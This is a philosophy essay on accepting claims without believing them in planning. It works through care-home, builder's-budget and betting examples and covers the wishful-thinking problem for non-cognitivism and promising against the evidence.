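# Acceptance Without Belief in Planning, and the Problem of Wishful Thinking

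## The question and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of action, to accept a claim is to use it as a premise in working out what to do, whether or not one believes it. Moral philosophers use "acceptance" for the state of mind, whatever it turns out to be, of a person who agrees with a sentence such as "lying is wrong". They need a vague word because they disagree about whether that state is a belief. Both groups have had to ask how far other attitudes can replace belief in reasoning, and in particular whether a person can form new beliefs about the world by reasoning from premises that she does not believe or that do not describe the world. Such reasoning sometimes looks like ordinary logic and sometimes like wishful thinking, and it is hard to say what separates the two cases.

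Suppose the manager of a care home has to move forty residents to a hospital beyond the hills because the river in their valley is rising. She plans from three premises. The first is that the bridge is closed, which she believes because the police told her so this morning. The second is that the trip will take three hours. She doesn't believe this, because the drive usually takes about two, but she packs enough oxygen for three. The third is that they must not leave anyone behind. She has never doubted this, but it is not a prediction, and she knows that evacuations sometimes do leave people behind.

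All three premises help her decide what to do. She takes the hill road, loads the extra cylinders and sends the minibus back for a second run if one is not enough. The puzzle arises only when she uses the premises to draw conclusions about the facts. She can infer from the bridge closure that the hill road will be busy, and believe it. A noon departure and a three-hour trip imply that the residents will arrive at three, but if a nurse at the hospital asks when she really expects them, she should say two.

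The value is harder. Suppose a colleague has told her that if they must not leave anyone behind, the bus depot has already sent a second bus. (He thinks the man who runs the depot always does the right thing.) She agrees with him, and she also agrees that they must not leave anyone behind. By ordinary logic, she may now believe that a second bus is on its way. But if her conviction about leaving people behind is closer to a wish than to a belief, then a wish has helped to persuade her that there is a bus. The colleague's remark is a mixed conditional, an "if" sentence with a value claim in one part and a factual claim in the other. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from such sentences.

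### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

A belief is an attitude that represents the world as being a certain way and is faulty if the world is not that way. If the bridge is open, the manager's belief is mistaken, however good her reasons for trusting the police. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The manager's credence that the drive will take three hours or more might be 0.1.

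A desire-like attitude, such as wanting, approving or planning, moves a person to act and does not represent how things are. The manager wants everyone out. If one resident is still upstairs, that gives the manager a reason to go upstairs, but it does not make her desire mistaken.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his cart. The two lists may match word for word, but if the detective's list doesn't match the cart, he should correct the list, whereas if the shopper's doesn't, he should change what is in the cart. A belief is like the detective's list in that it should fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's in that the world has to change to fit it.

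The manager's three-hour figure is not clearly a belief or a desire. If the drive takes two hours, she made no mistake in packing for three, and she does not want it to take three.

Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, finds in James Pryor's discussion of Donald Davidson one possible explanation of why direction of fit should matter to what a premise can support. On this account, a state can justify a belief only by standing in a logical relation to it, and only a state that represents the world as being some way can do that. This principle is substantial and does not follow from the shopping lists. Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, rejects what it implies and argues that under certain conditions a person can justifiably base a factual belief on a desire-like state.

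An attitude's inferential role is what it leads a reasoner to conclude, together with other attitudes, and what it rules out. The term leaves open what the attitude is. The manager's belief about the bridge and a map lead her to conclude that she must drive over the hills, and the belief rules out telling the driver that the bridge is open. It plays this role whenever the bridge comes up. Her three-hour figure plays a similar role while she is packing, but almost none when she talks to the nurse.

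### Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking

Non-cognitivism here means the view that judging something wrong or good is having a desire-like attitude, not a belief. Its supporters differ over which attitude. In *how not to avoid wishful thinking*, Schroeder (2009) lists several candidates, including two from Allan Gibbard, the acceptance of norms and later a state of planning, and one from James Dreier, a kind of preference. On the planning version, the manager's judgment that they must not leave anyone behind is something like a plan never to do so. Cognitivists say that she believes a moral proposition, which is true or false just as her belief about the bridge is.

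Both sides can accept that beliefs and desire-like attitudes occur together. Kalderon points out in *Moral Pyrrhonism and Noncognitivism* that a cognitivist can allow that someone who thinks it wrong to kill animals for food is also averse to it, and a non-cognitivist can allow that a woman who thinks it was wrong of her to lie to a friend believes that she lied. They disagree about which kind of attitude the moral judgment is. There are also hybrid theories, on which the moral judgment itself combines a desire-like attitude with an ordinary factual belief. Schroeder sets these aside because the factual belief lets them avoid the problem of wishful thinking in a way that pure non-cognitivism cannot.

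The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes non-cognitivism from a view easily confused with it, that to call an act right is to say that one approves of it. A speaker who says that she approves does in a sense express her approval, but she does so by stating a fact about herself, which she can believe like any other fact. Similarly, a manager who says "I am determined to leave nobody behind" is reporting her state of mind, and the report might serve as evidence for something. On the non-cognitivist view, "we must not leave anyone behind" expresses that determination without reporting anything.

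Wishful thinking is changing one's view of the facts to fit one's desires or feelings, without evidence. Guan (2014), in *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism*, uses two examples from Robert Mabrito to distinguish it from bringing one belief into line with others. Rachel has heard that her friend John is either in his office or in the library. Someone who has just come from the library tells her that he is not there, so she concludes that he is in his office. Jennifer is in line for a promotion and has no good reason to think either that she will get it or that she will not. When her circumstances change and the extra money becomes very important to her, she develops a strong desire for the promotion and comes to believe that she will get it, although she has learned nothing new about her prospects.

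The definition includes the words "without evidence" because a desire can sometimes be evidence. If Jennifer had known that her firm promotes whoever wants the job most, the fact that she now wanted it badly would have been evidence about her chances, and it would not have been wishful to say so.

When the care-home manager concludes that there is a second bus, is she like Rachel or like Jennifer? Dorr's *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking* (2002) raised the general form of this worry against non-cognitivists. In Dorr's example, Edgar changes his mind about the morality of lying and then comes to believe something about the afterlife. The worry applies only to desire-like premises. Schroeder observes that nobody is suspicious when a person bases a belief on a credence of 0.6, because a credence is already an attitude to how things are.

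### Two senses of "accept"

Practical acceptance is treating a claim as a premise in deliberation for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The manager practically accepts that the trip will take three hours. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that such acceptance can be reasonable in one context and not in another, and that it is neither belief nor mere supposition nor pretence. His larger subject is planning. A planner settles some things in advance instead of choosing every act on the spot, and these prior intentions and partial plans become, as Bratman puts it, inputs to later reasoning. The manager's decision to leave at noon is a partial plan. It leaves open who will drive, but from now on she plans everything else around it.

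L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar line in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treating belief as a passive feeling and acceptance as an active policy. He asked, for instance, whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. The distinction casts doubt on the requirement that nobody may rely on a claim in practical reasoning without believing it, which Muñoz (2017) describes as familiar but "alleged". If that requirement were real, the manager would be at fault for packing three hours of oxygen based on a figure she does not believe, yet she does not seem to have done anything wrong.

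Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, does not treat practical acceptance as a separate attitude. He would say that the manager believes a three-hour trip is possible and badly wants not to run out of oxygen. He also records an older disagreement about how belief and acceptance are related. Robert Stalnaker, who introduced "acceptance" as a technical term for treating a proposition as true in some way, counted belief as one kind of acceptance, while Bratman and Cohen hold that a person can have either without the other. The definition above does not depend on who is right.

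Acceptance in the neutral sense is whatever state of mind a person is in when she agrees to a sentence, whether a belief or something else. Kalderon stipulates this meaning so that cognitivists and non-cognitivists can describe their dispute without begging the question. He takes the usage from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, whose work shows that a neutral word is useful outside ethics too. Van Fraassen holds that physicists who accept theories about electrons need only believe the theories' claims about observable things and commit themselves to continuing research in their terms.

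Dorr asked whether accepting the premises of a certain valid argument, one of them moral, can ever give someone reason to come to accept its conclusion. He uses "accept" because the parties disagree about what it is to think that lying is wrong. They agree that accepting an ordinary factual conclusion is believing it. No one in his example is adopting a premise only temporarily.

Kalderon distinguishes tentative from full acceptance, and arguments about one do not carry over to the other without further premises. Someone who rejects the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory, may accept it tentatively to see what follows from it. A physicist may tentatively accept general relativity as a very good approximation, ready to drop it when something better comes along. A person who fully accepts a claim regards the matter as closed and relies on the claim in a wide range of contexts.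 Kalderon argues that even if the physicist's tentative acceptance falls short of belief, this does not show that accepting a scientific theory is never a matter of believing it, and that the same holds for tentative acceptance of a moral claim. The care-home manager will drop the three-hour figure once the cylinders are loaded, but she will keep her conviction about leaving people behind. So the fact that she can plan on three hours without believing it is no evidence that her conviction is not a belief.

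The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if people may believe factual conclusions on the basis of their values, the manager still could not believe that the residents will arrive at three. She chose three hours because running out of oxygen is far worse than carrying a spare cylinder, and that reason has no bearing on how long the drive takes. To treat values in the same way, someone would have to add that people's reasons for holding them also have no bearing on the facts. A cognitivist will not accept that, and a non-cognitivist would need to argue for it.

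### Three questions in one

What the manager's premises may support is really three questions, and an attitude can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The question is whether accepted attitudes must combine with other premises as beliefs do, so that someone who accepts both a value and a mixed conditional has to accept what follows in order to be coherent. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. Kalderon (2007), in *Moral Fictionalism, the Frege-Geach Problem, and Reasonable Inference*, separates entailment, which is a relation between sentences or propositions, from inference, which is a change in somebody's view. Schroeder makes the related point that the premises of a valid argument commit a reasoner who accepts them to the conclusion, but she can discharge the commitment by giving up a premise. In an example from John Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, a person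 believes that mammals do not lay eggs, and so that if platypuses lay eggs they are not mammals. When she finds out that platypuses do lay eggs, she cannot coherently leave her other beliefs as they were. Given what zoologists know about platypuses, the sensible course is to give up the conditional.

Whether the conclusions may be believed or only accepted is a separate question from the one about combination, and the three-hour figure shows that the two can have different answers. The manager can combine that figure with a noon departure and use the result, arrival at three, to decide how much oxygen to load, but she is not entitled to believe it. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Problem of Moral-Based Epistemic Reasons*, Long gives an example of wishful thinking in the form of a valid argument: if I hope that my proposal will be accepted, it will be; I do hope so; therefore it will be. Long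 says that it would be irrational to accept both premises and refuse the conclusion, but that the argument is still a paradigm of wishful thinking. He puts the fault in the "if" premise, which nobody should have accepted on those terms. The manager's mixed conditional is not obviously bad in that way. Her colleague had a reason for it, based on the character of the man at the depot, so if her belief in the second bus is wishful, there must be another explanation.

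If the manager's conviction combines with her other premises exactly as a belief would, and she may believe the factual conclusions she draws with its help, one might wonder in what sense it is not a belief. A non-cognitivist can appeal to direction of fit and say that the conviction still does not represent anything. A critic can reply that an attitude with the whole inferential role of a belief should be called one. Hengst wants to keep both descriptions, and holds that moral beliefs are dispositions to be in states that resemble desires. Choosing a label cannot settle whether the conviction is a belief in the sense used here, because a belief in that sense must be faulty when the world is not as believed. It is a further question whether playing a belief's part in reasoning is enough to make an attitude faulty in that way.

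## Working assumptions: accepting a claim for a purpose

The care-home manager's three-hour figure resembles an example Bratman used to introduce acceptance in a context. Someone planning a large construction project must decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages. His subcontractors can each give him only a range of possible costs, and he is not sure he has enough money. He therefore takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and works out on that basis whether he can afford to do everything at once. If he were betting on the total, with the prize going to the closest guess, he would reason differently.

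Bratman also gives cases that don't involve caution. In one, a man's close friend is charged with a terrible crime. The evidence is strong, but the friend says he is innocent. Loyalty may be a good reason for the man to take his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, and so to invite him, though he should not do so if he ended up on the jury. In another, a soldier doubts that he will live through the day and says so in a letter. He still plans his daily tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to make it, since he could hardly plan the day otherwise.

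Paglieri lists five kinds of practical pressure in Bratman's examples. People accept claims because doing so simplifies their reasoning, because a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other, because they have to cooperate with others, because they have special ties to someone, or because they could not plan at all without assuming something. Bratman admits that simplicity alone does not show that acceptance differs from belief, since someone who ignores a remote possibility to save time may well believe that it won't happen. In the other cases, the reason for accepting the claim is plainly not evidence for it, as when a man accepts that his friend is innocent out of loyalty, which does not make the friend any less likely to be guilty.

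Bratman contrasts acceptance with belief in four respects. A belief does not vary with context, it aims at the truth, people cannot normally adopt it at will, and they are supposed to fit it together with everything else they believe. What a person accepts can reasonably change from one context to the next, for reasons that have no bearing on its truth. She can choose to accept it, and she does not have to combine it with what she accepts in other contexts. So the man does not contradict himself if he plans the dinner on the assumption that his friend is innocent and then goes to court with an open mind.

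Bratman calls a person's beliefs her default cognitive background, which is what she takes for granted unless she decides otherwise. She can add to this background by accepting something she does not believe, or leave out something she does believe. For example, a juror who has read about the defendant's earlier convictions may believe the report but ignore it in her reasoning because the judge told her to.

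Accepting a claim involves more than supposing it. Someone who supposes a claim wants to see what would follow if it were true, without having to act on it. In an example from Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a person can easily suppose that a horde of angry elephants is outside her apartment. To accept it, she would have to stay indoors, cancel her appointments and perhaps call the police, which is very hard for someone who believes the street is empty.

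Pretence also differs from acceptance in whether people use the claim in their own reasoning. Peters (2026) gives a current example in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* A company may advertise its chatbot as a friend who cares, but admit on a less prominent page that it has no feelings. The people who run the company do not reason as if the chatbot cares. A user might instead accept, as a precaution, that the chatbot is conscious, because wrongly denying it could do more harm than wrongly assuming it. She then decides how to treat the chatbot on that premise, although she does not believe it.

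### Policies and the beliefs behind them

Cohen defines acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when working out how to act or what to conclude in some context. A person can accept a claim without feeling that it is true. A defence lawyer who believes that her client is guilty, for example, can accept that he is innocent for the purposes of the trial. *Mind and Supermind* builds on Cohen's definition and treats acceptance as a commitment to act in a certain way, which is to use the claim as a premise, whereas someone who makes a promise or forms an intention commits herself to an act.

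On Cohen's account, people accept every premise they use in practical reasoning, including the ones they believe. The care-home manager therefore accepts that the bridge is closed in the same sense that she accepts the three-hour figure. Soter reads Bratman as seeing an important psychological difference between these cases, because the manager has to override her own estimate to plan on three hours but overrides nothing to plan on the bridge being closed. Either account works for questions about wishful thinking, since both allow that people sometimes accept what they do not believe.

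In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen also asks whether people must believe everything that their beliefs entail, or only accept everything entailed by what they accept. Probability favours the second, weaker requirement, because a planner who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten independent estimates should be only about 35 per cent sure that all ten are right. He may reasonably believe each estimate and doubt the total. But once he has accepted all ten for his budget, he has to plan for their sum.

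Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, adds to Bratman's contrasts that beliefs come in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. Someone who sees clouds and a bad forecast may be fairly confident of rain but not certain, because such signs often come to nothing in her region. She dislikes both carrying an umbrella and getting wet, but instead of weighing these against the chance of rain, she takes it for granted that it will rain and picks up the umbrella. Her belief and her acceptance agree in this case, but Engel thinks that she acts on what she accepts. The two can also conflict. Engel remarks that it is good manners to accept that the person reading a paper is not boring, and to repress one's yawns.

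Engel nevertheless holds that acceptance rests on belief. In *Dispositional Belief, Assent, and Acceptance* (1999), he describes acceptances as further layers of a person's dispositional attitudes of belief, though with voluntary elements. An example he takes from Kant helps show why someone might think so. A physician whose patient is in danger does not know what the disease is. He settles on consumption as the best explanation of the symptoms and treats the patient for it, aware that another doctor might come closer to the truth. The physician believes that the patient is in danger, that the symptoms fit consumption and that he has to do something. Without those beliefs he would have no reason to accept the diagnosis, but having them does not mean that he believes the diagnosis itself.

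### The builder's budget

A simple example helps show which of a belief's roles an accepted claim has. A builder is planning a three-storey house. She thinks that total costs of 90, 100 and 110 thousand pounds are equally likely, and she has 105 thousand to spend. A surveyor will price the design exactly next week, but the builder has to settle the plans today. Running out of money halfway would ruin her, so for planning purposes she accepts that the house will cost 110 thousand. That would leave her five thousand short, so she drops the third storey. This saves 15 thousand whatever the rest costs, which brings the worst case down to 95 thousand.

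While the plans are still on the table, her brother offers her an even-money bet of £300 that the surveyor will price the original design above 105. If she believed that it would cost 110, she would take the bet. But her credence that the price will exceed 105 is only 1/3, so she would lose £100 on average and should refuse. She would need odds better than two to one to make the bet worth taking.

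| Role that a belief has | Does the accepted claim have it? | In the builder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Premise in reasoning from ends to means | Yes | She wants a finished house, takes the cost to be 110, and drops a storey |
| Consistency within a context | Yes | She cannot also order marble floors on the assumption that the house will cost 90 |
| Drawing consequences | Yes, for the plan | She concludes that the full design would leave her five thousand short |
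| Fixing bets | Not where her credences already settle them | She refuses even money on a price above 105 |
| Raising credence | No | Her credence in a price above 105 stays at 1/3 |
| Carrying over to other contexts | No | If a friend asks what she expects the full design to cost, she says about 100 |

These roles are enough to make the assumption useful. On Bratman's theory of planning, a person's plans have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so she discards options that would make them inconsistent. The builder's beliefs do not rule out a third storey, since she will probably have enough money for it. Once she accepts 110, that assumption rules it out, and she can stop thinking about it. She does not have to consider three possible totals in every later decision about windows, cranes and bank loans.

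The shortfall of five thousand, like the care-home manager's arrival at three, is a conclusion for planning only, so the builder should not tell the bank that she expects it. Her credence stays at 1/3 because deciding to plan on 110 gave her no evidence about what carpenters charge.

*Belief and contextual acceptance* (Cresto, 2010) offers a formal model in which acceptance and credence are less independent. Agents in that model can rationally shift their credences to change what they accept in some contexts, and the shift may change their beliefs as a side effect. This would be a bad method for the builder. If she came to accept 110 by raising her credence in it to, say, 0.9, and then used the new credence everywhere, she would take her brother's bet and expect to win. To avoid this, she would have to use the raised figure only for planning, and then it would look much more like an accepted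 probability than like her real degree of confidence.

### Accepting a probability

People can accept probabilities in this way, which complicates Engel's claim that acceptance is all or nothing. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, describes someone who has lost her keys. Her credence that they are in her office is between 1 and 5 per cent, but her partner won't help her look unless she grants that the probability is 25 per cent. She needs the help, so she accepts 25 per cent for the search, and they use that figure to decide where to look and for how long.

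Her credence has not changed. Suppose a colleague offers her a bet that wins three dollars if the keys are in the office and loses one dollar if they are not. At a probability of 25 per cent, the bet is fair. At 5 per cent it loses 80 cents on average, and at 1 per cent it loses 96 cents, so she should turn it down even while she is searching the office. In another of Lennertz's examples, a hiker is between 51.073 and 54.924 per cent confident of rain, based on complex weather models. She accepts 50 per cent when deciding whether to carry a heavy umbrella, because this simplifies the calculation without significantly changing the answer.

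Lennertz leaves open what a person accepts in such cases. The person might fully accept a proposition about probability, or might accept to a degree the ordinary proposition that the keys are in the office, much as one can believe it to a degree. The first option is compatible with Engel's claim that acceptance is all-or-nothing.

Accepting a probability does sometimes settle a bet. Lennertz developed his account for people whose evidence is too thin to support a precise credence. Someone might be between 10 and 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow, with no particular figure in between. A stranger offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not, and straight afterwards a second bet with the payoffs reversed. If she takes both, she makes $5 whatever the weather. But if she reasons from 80 per cent about the first bet, she expects to lose $5 on average, and if she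 then reasons from 10 per cent about the second, she expects to lose $7.50. She would refuse both and miss a certain $5. The philosopher Adam Elga used cases like this to argue that nobody should have imprecise credences, on the grounds that there is no plausible rule for acting on them.

Sarah Moss replied that when such a person acts, she must identify with one precise credence from her range. Lennertz interprets identifying with a credence as accepting a probability. If the woman accepts a 50 per cent chance of rain, each bet is worth $2.50 to her and she takes both. Whatever single figure she accepts, she should take at least one, since the bet against rain is worth taking below 60 per cent and the bet on rain above 40. She could still refuse both by changing what she accepts between the two offers. Lennertz considers repeated, effortless switching irrational, because a person who keeps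 changing her assumptions cannot use them to reach a decision.

The builder has no such gap to fill, because her credence of 1/3 is enough to determine that she should refuse her brother's bet. The woman's credence in rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, which doesn't determine what she should do. She can decide by accepting a figure within that range, which conflicts with nothing she believes and leaves her credence unchanged.

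### Holding a belief back

On Soter's gating view, someone who reasons from a claim contrary to what she believes stops the belief from having its usual effects. Beliefs normally guide inference, attention and action without supervision, so she has to notice when the belief is about to influence her, block it, and redirect her thinking to fit what she has accepted.

Accepting a claim one does not believe is not hard in a narrow context. Someone who believes her friend will probably be late for lunch can accept that he will be on time. She arrives a few minutes early, makes no other plans for lunch and tries not to dwell on the other times he kept her waiting. A father who thinks his child has lied to him about something important, but decides to take the child's word in general, has a much harder task. His suspicion will come up whenever he makes a decision that involves the child, and he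 will have to notice it and set it aside each time. On this view, accepting a claim takes repeated effort, and people can be better or worse at it. Someone who is tired or distracted is likely to fall back on what she believes.

Soter's evidence comes from research on how people regulate emotions. Psychologists distinguish ways of preventing an emotion from arising, such as avoiding a situation, from ways of controlling its effects once it has arisen. For example, a person who keeps a straight face after seeing something disgusting still feels disgusted. In the experiments Soter cites, this kind of suppression took mental effort and interfered with other demanding tasks. Soter argues that people can apply the same mechanisms to beliefs, controlling what a belief leads them to think and do without changing the belief itself.

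The analogy makes the gating view plausible but does not test it. The experiments are about emotions, and the best-known ones are about suppressing facial and bodily expression, whereas the main effects of a belief are further thoughts. Soter grants that thoughts may be especially hard to suppress. A more direct test would be to have people plan from a figure they do not believe while keeping a long number in memory, and see how often their own estimates influenced the plan. The gating view also fits some acceptances better than others. The host who takes his friend's innocence for granted may have to suppress his suspicions all evening, but the builder only has to write down 110 and do the subtraction.

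Soter qualifies the idea that acceptance leaves belief unchanged. Someone who accepts a claim for a long time will look for different evidence and pay attention to different things. The father who has decided to trust his child may stop checking the child's stories, and so never find the facts that would have confirmed his suspicion. After a year he may believe that the child is honest because his policy changed the evidence that reached him, even though he neither inferred this from what he accepted nor aimed to believe it.

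### Belief under another name?

Some philosophers doubt that psychology needs a separate attitude of acceptance. Thompson, in *Believe It or Not*, warns that the arguments for adding one new belief-like state would support adding all sorts of others, and prefers explanations that use belief and other familiar states. One such explanation might be that the builder really does believe the house will cost 110, but her refusal of the bet is strong evidence against that. Saying that she believes it only while she is planning doesn't help, because her brother offered the bet while she was planning, and she could refuse it without changing any figure in the plans.

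Paglieri's objection is harder to answer, because he explains such choices by people's other beliefs and their goals, without saying that they believe what they accept. The builder's case supports him fairly well. Suppose the third storey is worth 10 thousand pounds more to her than it costs, and running out of money would cost her 40 thousand. If she builds all three storeys, she has two chances in three of gaining 10 thousand and one in three of losing 40 thousand, an average loss of nearly 7 thousand. She should drop the third storey, and we can work this out without assuming that the house will cost 110 thousand.

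It also shows when she ought not to accept 110. If running out of money would cost her only 15 thousand, building all three storeys would bring an average gain of about 1.7 thousand, and planning on the worst case would be too cautious. So the builder's assumption should depend on her credences and desires, much as one would expect on Engel's view. Bratman can grant this and still say that people with limited time do not do the full calculation for every choice. The builder makes a rough judgment that 110 is the safe figure and reasons from it from then on. An account that mentioned only her credences and desires might predict her choices correctly but misdescribe her reasoning.

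Paglieri explains the other two cases in the same way. The host and the juror have the same beliefs about the accused man, but the host wants to be loyal and the juror wants to reach a true verdict. The soldier thinks that giving in to despair would keep him from his duty. The explanation of the host seems incomplete. Loyalty gives him a motive, but he also needs a premise to work out where to seat his friend and what to tell the other guests, and he uses the premise that his friend did nothing wrong. Paglieri has the stronger argument about the soldier, though there is a simpler explanation than duty. The soldier can plan what to do if he is still alive at noon, and he has nothing to decide if he is dead, so he never needs to assume that he will live.

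In place of Bratman's account, Paglieri proposes that accepting a claim means being disposed to act on it or believe it when certain conditions hold. The builder is disposed to act on the figure of 110 if she is deciding what to build. On his view, believing a claim means being ready to act on it under any conditions, and he challenges anyone to find an unconditional acceptance that is not a belief. His definition of belief seems too strict. A woman who is sure that she locked the front door may still go back to check before a month abroad, and most people would say that she believed all along that it was locked.

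Soter's account suggests a possible case of the unconditional acceptance that Paglieri cannot find. Someone who always succeeded in accepting a claim, in every context, could draw the same inferences and do the same things as a believer. Soter would still not call her a believer, because she would need constant effort to do what a believer does by default. Paglieri would say that she believes the claim, since she acts on it in all circumstances. The builder is far from this case, since she won't bet even £300 on the figure she is using to design her house.

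## Intentions and promises: commitments about one's own actions

The builder's assumption that her house will cost 110 thousand has no effect on what carpenters charge. But she chooses how many storeys to build, so once she has decided to drop the third, she will probably build two. She can therefore tell the bank that the house will have two storeys, order the windows and hire a smaller crane.

Intentions resemble desires in their direction of fit, but they are much better guides to the future than most desires. Anyone who read the list Anscombe's shopper was carrying could guess fairly well what would be in his cart an hour later. Planners rely on their own intentions in the same way.

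A planner can usually also believe that she will do what she intends, because she has ordinary evidence for it: she knows that she has decided, and that she mostly does what she decides to do. But someone who makes a resolution that people tend to break, such as giving up smoking, may have good evidence that she will fail. She still has to plan on succeeding if the resolution is to be worth much. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe, partly because they disagree about what an intention is.

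### Does intending involve believing?

Cognitivists about intention hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, and non-cognitivists deny this. Despite the names, neither view implies a position on moral judgment. Someone could agree with Gibbard that value judgments are something like plans and still hold that planning to do something involves believing that one will do it.

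The strongest form of cognitivism holds that an intention to do something is itself a belief that one will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler defend this view in *Intending is Believing* with an example from Anscombe. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may have concluded this from how little she has studied, or she may have decided to fail, perhaps to impress somebody. Marušić and Schwenkler say that she believes the same thing in both cases, and that in the second her belief is an intention because she holds it on the ground that failing is worth doing.

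Their most important argument here comes from planning. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet friends there and not in New York, and she books a bicycle tour to Versailles. This makes sense if she believes she will be in Paris, but it would be puzzling if she thought the question was still open. Even a strong desire to go would not require her to plan anything. People also express intentions and beliefs in the same words, since "I'm going to Paris in February" can announce a decision or a prediction. Marušić and Schwenkler don't regard these arguments as conclusive and claim only to have the simplest explanation.

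The main argument on the other side is that people seem to intend things they are not at all sure they will do. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but doubts that he will, because he is likely to go into autopilot once he is on his bicycle. In an example from Alfred Mele, a basketball player intends to make a free throw that he thinks he may well miss. In Davidson's example, which the blog post *Setiya on intentional action* (2009) retells, a teacher intends to make ten carbon copies at once but can't tell whether he is pressing hard enough.

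Marušić and Schwenkler reply that such people have only partial intentions, and partial beliefs to match. Someone who thinks she may change her mind about a party weakly intends to go and weakly believes that she will. The basketball player is fully committed, but his intention is conditional. He intends to make the shot provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly, and on that condition he believes that he will make it. This reply keeps intention and belief together, but almost anyone can believe that he will make a shot provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly, and neither the player nor his coach could plan much around that belief. This is a problem for the reply because the usefulness of intentions in planning was supposed to be a reason for thinking that they are beliefs.

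*Strong cognitivist weaknesses* (2023) rejects Marušić and Schwenkler's defence, partly because it can't account for several features of intentions and of how people express them. *Why cognitivism?* examines the standard arguments for cognitivism, including the one from planning, and finds none of them compelling. The planning argument does look weaker on a second reading. Petra has decided to go to Paris and nothing stands in her way, so she probably will be there, and a non-cognitivist can say that she books the tour because of that evidence. Clark takes a position in between in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holding that nobody can intend to do something without believing that she will, but that the belief is no part of the intention.

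Petra's case can't decide between these views, because her intention and her evidence both tell her to plan on Paris.

### Promising against the evidence

In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) describes someone whose evidence conflicts with her intention. She decides to quit smoking, throws away her cigarettes, tells her family she won't smoke any more and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. She has also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no reason to think she is unusual. Her doctor, who knows everything about her decision, should expect her to smoke again. A couple at their wedding are in a similar position if they have seen the divorce rates.

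Two plausible principles conflict in these cases. People should not believe what is probably false given their evidence. But a person's decision doesn't seem serious, or her promise sincere, unless she believes she will follow through. The problem can arise even if success is more likely than failure. If a friend's train has a 0.66 chance of being on time, nobody can honestly say outright that it will be. Marušić thinks a bride who gives her marriage a 0.66 chance of lasting is no better placed to promise that it will.

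One could avoid the conflict by never making such promises, but then one could not promise to look after one's elderly parents or to save up for a house. D'Cruz (2015), in *Promising to Try*, recommends promising to try instead, as responsible people typically do when they see a significant chance of failure. Marušić replies that trying to quit smoking is either as hard as quitting, if it means refusing a cigarette when one badly wants it, or so easy that it is hardly worth promising. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić adds that a person who promises only to try to do what is entirely up to her hides a choice, because she makes it sound as if the outcome depended on circumstances. This seems right about promises of fidelity, but less clearly right about a friend who says he'll try to be on time, since he usefully warns anyone relying on him.

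A non-cognitivist about intention can say that the smoker should intend to quit without believing that she will. Marušić objects that if she expressed both her intention and her expectation, she would have to say "I will quit, and I probably won't". That is as odd as saying "It's raining, but I believe it isn't", an example of Moore's paradox. "I intend to quit, but I'll probably fail" sounds fine, but Marušić thinks it expresses less than a full intention, just as "I believe it's raining" often expresses less than full belief.

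Davidson suggested instead that saying "I will" may imply a belief even though intending does not. This would explain why the sentence sounds odd without finding fault with the smoker's state of mind. It helps less with promises, because promising requires telling someone what you will do. Marušić finds it implausible that a promise could be acceptable only because the promiser kept quiet about her doubts.

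Perhaps she could accept that she will quit, in Bratman's sense of practical acceptance, without believing it. Marušić doubts that Bratman would recommend this, because what a person accepts can change with the context, whereas a promise has to last. In his example, a host believes that her friend Caitlin probably can't come to dinner, but sets a place for her and cooks enough food in case she comes. The host still couldn't promise her son, who adores Caitlin, that Caitlin will be there.

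The example doesn't quite show what Marušić needs it to show, since Caitlin's evening is not the host's to decide, and that alone might explain why the host can't promise it. Marušić's point about context is stronger, because someone who took her own fidelity for granted only while planning the honeymoon would not have committed herself to much. But a non-cognitivist can say that she lacks a lasting intention, and that she would not need a belief as well.

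### Believing on practical grounds

Marušić himself argues that the smoker should believe she will quit, provided it is reasonable for her to decide to. She can answer the question "Will I smoke again?" by predicting on the basis of her evidence or by deciding on the basis of her reasons for and against smoking, and she should decide when the matter is up to her. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) claims a little more cautiously that these practical reasons partly determine whether the belief is rational.

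Marušić defines "up to her" without mentioning evidence. Something is up to a person if the only way she could fail to do it is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to the smoker, because she can fail only by lighting a cigarette. Getting into Yale's law school is not up to an applicant, who may try as hard as she can and still lose to better candidates. On this definition, quitting can be up to the smoker even though the statistics show that it is difficult. Marušić points out that people can have a duty to do difficult things, such as being faithful or telling the truth under threat, which would make no sense if difficulty took away their freedom to do them.

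Bratman pressed Marušić on whether this is wishful thinking. The smoker wants to quit and comes to believe, against the evidence, that she will. Jennifer, who came to expect a promotion because she needed the money, seems to have done much the same. Marušić largely accepts the description but denies that there is always something wrong with wishful thinking. He borrows the philosopher David Velleman's phrase "licensed wishful thinking". The smoker can stay off cigarettes, whereas Jennifer can't get a promotion by deciding to have one. Velleman distinguished accepting a claim to reflect the truth from accepting it to create the truth. Marušić says the smoker's belief is of the second kind, and so aims at the truth although it goes against her evidence.

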